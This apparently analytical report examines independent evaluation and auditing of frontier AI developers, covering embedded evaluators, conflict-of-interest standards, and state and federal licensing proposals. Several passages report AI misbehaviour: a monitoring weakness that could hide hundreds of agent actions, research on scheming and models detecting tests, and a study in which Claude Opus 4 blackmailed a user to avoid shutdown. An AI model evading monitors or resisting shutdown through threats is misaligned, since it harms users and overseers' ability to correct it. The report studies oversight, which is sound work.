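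Under Apollo's rules, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts one of the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a problem without her manager finding out therefore can't safely do so through Apollo. After the October dismissals, she would probably be especially reluctant to try.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that a process exists for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. It also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The reply addresses part of the complaint about who can talk, but not the one about privacy. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

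Korbak considers the whole programme a retreat. After the announcement, he argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees, instead of being hired for a specific job, and he called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short of the promise, but he is more positive about the programme. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to bring them in. OpenAI has called this a first phase, so the next set of agreements should show whether it intends to go further.

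Anthropic's programme has drawn a different complaint, that it is too small. Six METR employees have desks and company hardware there. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier lab, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process. Anthropic has acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. It also fails because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

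Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, which gives his view some support. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Its final terms with METR are the most generous in the table. Evaluators can evidently win concessions, at least when the company has made a public promise and journalists are asking about it.

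The companies restrict access because they worry that an evaluator might leak their secrets or take them to a competitor. The worry has some basis, since METR and Apollo work with several developers, and a detail of how one company trains its models could be very valuable to another. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Anthropic addresses this risk by isolating the six embedded researchers, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets without limiting what the six may see. OpenAI could isolate its evaluators in the same way and still let them read Slack.

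### The first reports

By late November 2026, none of OpenAI's four new engagements had produced a published report, and METR had not identified any published report as the work of its team inside Anthropic. Apollo didn't say when its four months would start. If they began at the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. The available reports come from earlier or separate projects, but they show how some of the same rules work in practice.

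METR and Redwood published the summary of their summer pilot at OpenAI on 22 October. It described several new weaknesses in the monitoring of agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. The summary is evidence that OpenAI will let evaluators publish bad news about its safeguards. But outsiders can't compare it with the 61-page report, so they can't tell whether it leaves out anything more serious. Apollo's right to discuss redactions is a clear improvement on the pilot's terms.

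METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one dated 20 October on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and one dated 5 November on the risks of automating AI research. On 5 November METR also released a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data supplied over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

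This finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. The company did not prevent its publication, which counts against the idea that Anthropic firmly controlled METR. But investors might well have taken rapid progress as good news.

Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, admitted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown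 Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

His argument about risk is reasonable, but it would justify removing the same evidence whether METR's estimate was right or wrong, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The missing evidence matters because METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the analysis. A second evaluator with the same access could check the estimate without making the data public, much as the engineering colleges repeated the Gujarat auditors' readings. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, but Anthropic also chose the redactions.

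## Rules the evaluators have written for themselves

METR's November study of Anthropic came with answers to a checklist that evaluators wrote for their own profession. The checklist is part of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to use it.

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the network's public launch in San Diego, lists speakers from those three organisations, the RAND Corporation, the University of Illinois and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, heads governance at Transluce and was formerly acting director of the American testing centre.

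### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency. An evaluator who adopts it publishes answers to questions about the conditions of the work and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio did this for its test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. KPBS reports that OpenAI had agreed to five, and that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and in the end got four. Readers of the disclosure can see how short the test was and give a reassuring result less weight, but the standard did not get SecureBio more time.

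The rules on independence have more gaps. AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that the evaluator disclose relevant conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the wording with conflict-of-interest policies in science and medicine. The question on employment covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while evaluating the system, so someone who left OpenAI last month can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

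Bak-Coleman found three cases of this kind. One evaluator on METR's November study was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR apparently told readers more than the question required. Another researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention the move. A former consultant to OpenAI co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o. None of this shows that anybody softened a finding. A conscientious evaluator might read the general duty to disclose conflicts as covering all three cases, but a specific question is harder to overlook.

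AEF-1 bars only the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it does, Goodfire's report on OpenAI could be too harsh.

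He also objects that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of access to the next model. Probably no checklist can, because an evaluator can have that hope without the developer saying anything.

### Conditions for working inside a developer

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter with stricter demands. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluators.

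They want evaluators to keep full editorial control. No frontier developer (a company building the most advanced models) should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. The ownership rule is broader than AEF-1 because it also rules out ownership by a competitor, though it might still allow a minority stake like the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire. Accenture would have trouble meeting the rule on other business, since it also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. The payment rule still lets an evaluator take an ordinary fee from the developer and hope for another next year, which was the problem in Gujarat.

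The signatories also ask each developer to admit several organisations, covering "a range of priority risk areas", and to let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. A developer would then find it harder to rely on one agreeable team. But the letter doesn't specify who decides which risks have priority, and if the companies choose the evaluators, they will to some extent choose the risks too.

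When they publish, evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. They should also be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies could redact reports only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is the loosest of these grounds. The redaction process would have a time limit, so a company couldn't delay a report for months.

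The last two conditions concern retaliation and access. Evaluators should be reasonably protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding should continue after an unflattering report. They should be able to talk to staff one-to-one and see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties. OpenAI's November terms fall well short of this.

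### Degrees of confidence in an audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the letter, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a fuller system. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, runs AVERI. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
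- At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Labelling a favourable report with its level would warn readers that an auditor at level 1 might have found nothing wrong because the company had left out an awkward document.

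To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who demands less access or accepts more control over the report. Standard terms wouldn't stop a company from looking for an auditor who judges leniently, so they also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

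| Lever of influence | Main safeguard | Who proposes it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | No payment that depends on findings | AI Evaluator Forum | The hope of another contract |
| Choice of auditor | Standard terms of engagement | Brundage and colleagues | The company may still choose the auditor |
| Later jobs | Cooling-off periods | Brundage and colleagues | Experienced staff are scarce |
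| Access | The same access as senior risk staff | AI Evaluator Forum | The company can refuse access to its next model |
| Publication | Full editorial control | AI Evaluator Forum | Redactions for intellectual property |
| Criteria | Auditors define their own measures | Brundage and colleagues | Who chooses the auditors, and for which risks |

Nobody yet enforces most of these rules. Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and a developer that ignores the letter risks only bad publicity. An evaluator could refuse to work on worse terms, but the developer might then hire a less demanding competitor. Brundage and colleagues propose that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards would need government approval and which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New state laws in California and Illinois may provide some enforcement. The European Union's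 AI Office has held a workshop on what should count as a qualified, independent outside evaluator, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Who the evaluators are and what they test

The people who wrote these rules belong to a small profession. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that it comprises a few dozen organisations worldwide. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including five from AVERI, three from METR, two from Apollo Research and one each from Transluce and Epoch AI. At least nine of the 48 also signed the Forum's letter. The paper says that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim.

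Some of these organisations share a funder. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025 and about $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. It also provided early funding for Apollo and once gave money to OpenAI. Before the name change, it offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better tests of AI capabilities, with a focus on global catastrophic risks, so research on harms such as discrimination in hiring would need another funder.

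Developers' money also reaches the profession, though METR refuses it. In 2023, leading developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million, according to an announcement from the fund reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Its grantees included SecureBio and the University of Illinois, which both had speakers at the Forum's launch. A grant from a shared pool gives any one developer less influence than a direct fee would.

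Many evaluators have also worked for developers or for each other. Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI, and two of Apollo's founders moved to Goodfire, so two of the four organisations inside OpenAI have former colleagues in common. Barnes has written that METR needs people who might otherwise work for developers and competes with developers to hire them. A long cooling-off period would make hiring them harder. METR would lose no staff under a duty to disclose jobs held in the past four years, on the PNAS model. Nobody has published a count of evaluators who came from developers, so their share of the whole profession is unknown.

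Many of them share an outlook that is older than the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern research on aligning AI with human values to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years before the article appeared. Many leading researchers say his writing on existential risk led them to enter the field. According to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Much of the work developed in companies and non-profits instead of universities.

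This background fits what the evaluators test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, and the loss of control that might follow. METR studies similar dangers, and SecureBio studies biological ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced seven assignments for outside evaluators. None is specifically about discrimination, privacy or jobs, though the broader ones, such as Transluce's, might touch on discrimination or privacy.

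There are exceptions. Transluce has evaluated how models behave in conversations about mental health, and the four kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing* include addiction to AI, self-harm and the theft of users' data, though not discrimination or job loss by name. However, the Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers who organised a workshop on outside evaluation in October 2024 listed biased decisions and non-consensual intimate images alongside bioweapons, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

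The difference may be partly practical. A university team can send a public chatbot a thousand loan applications and compare its answers by ethnic group, whereas a team studying pathogens needs a version without safety filters. But privileged access also brings attention, so evaluators inside the companies will probably have more influence on what developers and officials regard as an AI risk.

### The complaint about a like-minded group

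David Sacks made a version of this complaint in 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser. He called the tests behind reports of misbehaving models "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In his view, the evaluators exaggerate the danger. Some campaigners against superintelligence think the evaluators are too soft on developers, because the two groups have shared employers, donors and sometimes homes. These campaigners want competent evaluators with no connection to this circle.

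Defenders reply that expertise is rare and that a person's friends and housemates are weak evidence about their work. They would judge evaluators by their decisions and published findings, and METR and the British institute have both reported things that developers would have preferred to keep quiet. The signatories of the Forum's letter are also more varied than the main evaluators. They include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton.

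These replies answer the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of narrowness. A team can report everything it finds about scheming, however unwelcome, and never test whether a model treats women's job applications fairly. By Carpenter and Moss's standard that isn't capture, because it can happen without any company arranging it. Bringing in people with other specialities would remedy it, and donors and developers would have to pay for them or give them access.

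### Who has to prove what

Critics also object that even honest evaluation does harm, because it leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous. Leading AI researchers warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The critics argue that with so much at stake, a developer ought to show that its research is safe before continuing. Evaluation currently lets the developer go ahead until an outsider finds something wrong with a particular model. Tests can't establish that a model is safe, as Britain's institute has acknowledged, but officials may still take an evaluator's silence as reassurance. The critics also think that testing has drawn money and talent away from campaigning for laws that would make the tests matter.

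The result of the invented pathogen trial fell just short of statistical significance, so whether the developer can release the model depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can release it if outsiders have to prove danger, but if it has to prove safety itself, it must wait for a larger trial and probably pay for it.

Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist and that organisations already know how to run. The United States did not require drug makers to prove that new drugs work until 1962, when public outcry over a drug disaster led Congress to strengthen earlier laws. On this view, evaluators are laying the groundwork for stricter regulation, and some laws on advanced AI have already followed.

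Apollo's principles partly answer the objection. They start from the developer's claims about safety, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove, so the company at least has to make a case. METR also examines developers' arguments that their models are safe. But if the evaluator can't tell whether a claim is true, neither approach requires the developer to withhold the model. Only a law or a binding commitment could do that, and both those who think testing makes such a law more likely and those who think it makes one less likely are guessing about politics.

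### Whether the science can support a standard

In July 2025 the British institute criticised research on scheming. It found that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. It compared them with 1970s work in which excited researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

In a study by Anthropic, researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. A control would have helped readers interpret the result. If the model blackmailed the user in 80 of 100 runs when he planned to shut it down, and in 75 of 100 when he did not, a wish to survive would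 explain very little of the blackmail. The researchers defend such experiments as a way to find out what a model can do in particular circumstances, and don't claim that it will do the same in ordinary use.

Sacks welcomed the critique, and so did Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, which builds models that evaluators test. José Hernández-Orallo of Cambridge University told Transformer that he completely agreed that "the science of evaluation is non-existent". He nevertheless became an author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the Forum's letter. These positions are compatible because AEF-1 and the letter mainly cover the conditions of the work, such as time, access and disclosure. Even without a mature science of evaluation, an evaluator can report that it had four days to do the work or that one of its staff was negotiating for a job.

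The weakness matters more for the assurance levels and for accreditation, which would tell the public how far to trust a conclusion. An auditor with excellent access and no conflicts of interest could still use a test that measures the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test setting, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Accreditation might lead people to trust such results more than they should.

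Waiting for better science also has a drawback, because developers would go on designing tests in the meantime. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations, which look like neutral measurements. A standard could reduce that advantage without endorsing any particular test by requiring evaluators to publish their hypotheses, their control conditions, and the number of attempts it took to produce the behaviour they report.

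## Licensing private evaluators: California, Illinois and proposals for an industry body

Nobody can punish an evaluator who fills in the AEF-1 checklist badly. California will have more power over professional AI auditors under two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing suitable measures. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

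### California's register

From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, which is an audit of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a check on whether a developer had followed its framework would probably count. A trial of whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens might not, because it measures the model rather than the company's compliance. METR and SecureBio could therefore do much of their work without registering.

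The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), puts California's Government Operations Agency in charge of the register of auditors. Auditors pay for the register through an annual fee, which can't exceed the cost of running the scheme. Each auditor lists the laws it audits under, its certifications and its standard procedure, excluding trade secrets. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the violation.

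An auditor can't take on a client if a financial, business or job interest would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. It can't audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the client in the matter under audit. People working on an audit can't seek or negotiate a job with the client until they have finished. This rule would have barred the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic if METR's study had been a covered audit.

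An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor may well write the report with a job at the client in mind, and can start discussing it the day after signing.

The report goes to the client, and nobody has to publish it. It must describe the results, any weaknesses and the gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep it for ten years, which would help an investigator who already suspected something.

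Accountants must register, but the law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. The Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have far more auditing experience than AI evaluators, but they may know little about whether a model's safeguards work. The exemption also lets them enter a new market under their existing regulator. This advantage fits Stigler's theory that industries shape regulation for their own benefit, but it doesn't by itself prove that accountants wrote the clause.

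### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began in 2025 as a much bolder plan. In an early version, according to an official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private regulators, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If someone later sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

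That presumption could have saved developers a great deal of money. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $200 million, and certification would halve that. The certificate would save it $100 million, so a $2 million fee would hardly matter, and the developer would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write the standards that auditors would apply. The governor would have appointed five members: two from businesses that develop or use AI, one academic, one representative of civil society and one of workers. The other two seats were for the attorney general and the head of the accountancy board, or people they chose.

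*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, records interest groups' positions on the bill. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, had the support of the Omidyar Network and several AI safety and child protection groups. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to share the appointments so that no branch of government had undue influence, and it won legislative leaders the right to fill two of the seats. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that several states were writing rules that might conflict.

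In August, legislators dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. This removed the two seats reserved for business, along with those for workers and civil society. Commission members would have served four-year terms, whereas the governor can dismiss the agency's head at any time. The final law therefore gives industry less direct influence over the rules but makes it easier for a governor to change them. The Chamber had criticised the commission, but the public record doesn't show that this was why legislators dropped it.

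OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. It is hard to see OpenAI's support as a big company favouring rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, because a rival can decline a voluntary audit.

### What a verification organisation must do

Under the final text of SB 813, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency decides who qualifies as an independent verification organisation. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, measures and methods, so evaluators keep much of the authority over test design. But the agency writes the criteria for judging applicants, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't fix the number of each. Engineers from rival companies may catch one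 another's attempts to gain an advantage, though all would benefit from a standard that was cheap to meet.

A verification organisation can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided that no payment depends on the result. It can't depend on the company for its operations or management. As in Gujarat, the organisation still has a reason to please the company under these rules, because it may want next year's contract.

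The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's recognition. It must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and other failures of competence or integrity. Each organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. It may redact some details if it explains why. The report need not include its findings about any developer.

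Little of the original legal benefit remains. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court could treat the audit as evidence of care and still find against the developer. According to *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, such an audit could still help reduce a company's liability. With a weaker benefit, developers gain less from finding a lenient verifier, but they also have less reason to hire any verifier.

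### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois's SB 315 creates demand for private evaluators, which California's laws do not. From 2028, companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost, which makes it harder to argue that the law protects large companies from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

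According to the Assembly committee's summary, the bill that Illinois legislators passed gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need and requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Their reports describe their methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest those people have, how the auditors manage such conflicts, and any serious departure from the law. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the reports. The developer publishes a high-level summary for the public.

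The law has each developer write a safety framework and follow it, so the audit mostly tests whether the developer did what it said it would. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only if an amateur can use it to carry out an entire biological attack. In the invented pathogen trial, the model doubled the number of amateurs who could write a workable plan. The auditor could correctly report that the developer had followed its framework when it released that model. Even a perfectly independent auditor couldn't change this, because the developer still decides what counts as a pass.

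A 2025 version of California's SB 53 included a similar requirement for yearly outside audits of large developers, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed it. They have since required independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

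Nine days after signing the two auditor laws, Newsom ordered his officials to implement them faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish its main work on the register by December 2027. Newsom leaves office in January, so officials answering to his successor, Xavier Becerra, will write most of the rules.

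The order also convened a panel of four experts: Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the American testing centre; Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield had helped develop the idea behind SB 813. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The panel therefore included someone who already favoured the model it was reviewing, though that doesn't make her advice wrong.

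Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main ones. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and it could order an emergency shutdown. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The governor had asked whether verifiers should work on site. Testing during training would be difficult without access to a company's internal systems, but it wouldn't necessarily require verifiers to be in the building.

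The panel also wants to replace voluntary recognition with licences that the state can revoke if an auditor lacks independence or expertise. It suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

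Having the state assign evaluators would address both their hope of another fee and their fear of losing access, provided companies had to admit whoever the state sent. The panel proposes a surcharge on companies' audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, so companies would apparently still pay for their audits. If evaluators could also use CalCompute, they could run some tests on equipment that no developer controlled.

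The panel's proposals are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Becerra has supported funding for CalCompute. The panel let legislators decide whether officials would choose auditors by lot or by judgement. If officials used their judgement, a governor's appointee could assign a harsh auditor to a company the governor disliked.

### Federal plans

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal testing centre would license verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules and discipline them. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. A later bill, the Frontier Act, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports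 that Obernolte supports it and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September.

In June, Anthropic published its own proposal, which also asked Congress to require outside evaluation. Public or pooled money would pay for it where possible, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. Evaluators would review each company's risk report and could publish their disagreements, subject mainly to confidentiality. Anthropic's agreement with SecureBio four months later was more restrictive than this proposal, because it required Anthropic's approval before publication.

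| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Who picks the auditor? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | The developer and state officials; the public gets a summary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from a licensed list | The federal testing centre; the public gets combined results |
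| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, regularly | The developer | The public, apart from confidential details |

If the federal testing centre licensed private evaluators, political interference with it could do more damage. Officials who controlled the centre could put an unwelcome evaluator out of business across the country, and the others would have reason to avoid displeasing them. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the centre to publish its reasons for revoking a licence and by giving evaluators a right to appeal to a court.

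Dario Amodei's essay accompanying Anthropic's proposal lists four subjects for compulsory tests: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The list omits discrimination and privacy, as does the current American mandate. If Congress adopted the list, evaluators who specialise in discrimination or privacy would get little of the new work.

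### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different overseer, an industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private non-profit formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed the exchange's members. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them.

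Brokers fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. They also elect some of its governors, but governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. The term "self-regulation" leaves out this government oversight and the fact that brokers can't leave FINRA without giving up the business.

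FINRA's record is mixed. Its special committee concluded in 2009 that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's brokerage several years before his roughly $7 billion fraud collapsed. Its staff did not pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that they had authority over the certificates of deposit he was selling. The case is poor evidence that a government regulator would have done better, because the SEC did not stop Stanford until 2009, although its inspector general found that its examiners had suspected a fraud since 1997.

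Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), studied the disciplinary records that FINRA makes public. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm. FINRA hadn't kept repeat offenders out of the industry, but it had published enough for outsiders to discover this. Neither of California's new laws requires that much disclosure about AI developers.

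FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without losing much income. A similar body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten members, and each would provide much of its funding and compete with any other company the body punished. The members might be lenient with one another, or agree on standards that a newcomer would struggle to meet. They would also know the most about how models fail, which is the main argument for giving them a role.

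Expelling a developer would do little unless the law required developers to be members before they could release models. Even then, a private body's decision to expel might not be final. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because that would give a private organisation too much government power. An AI body would need a public agency that knew enough to review its decisions, but the American testing centre has a budget of only $10 million.

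### Boeing's employees and the aviation authority

Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft and wants regulation based on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has long delegated much of its checking, including design inspections, to employees paid by the manufacturers. Rules adopted in 2005 also let companies select and manage these delegates themselves. Boeing had around 1,500 of them, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

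The FAA delegated to Boeing much of the detailed review of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the delegates knew about this, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

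The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on other safety questions. This is closer to capture than the delegates' silence, because the public agency had the expert advice and rejected it. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical, reporting in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it.

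Congress largely agreed. A December 2020 law kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each delegate individually and to provide advisers for delegates to consult. It introduced penalties for managers who interfered with delegates' work. Before delegating decisions on certain new safety-critical features, the FAA also had to examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

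The reforms helped only in part. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by the same law found that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate, but that managers could still influence a delegate's pay and chances of being laid off.

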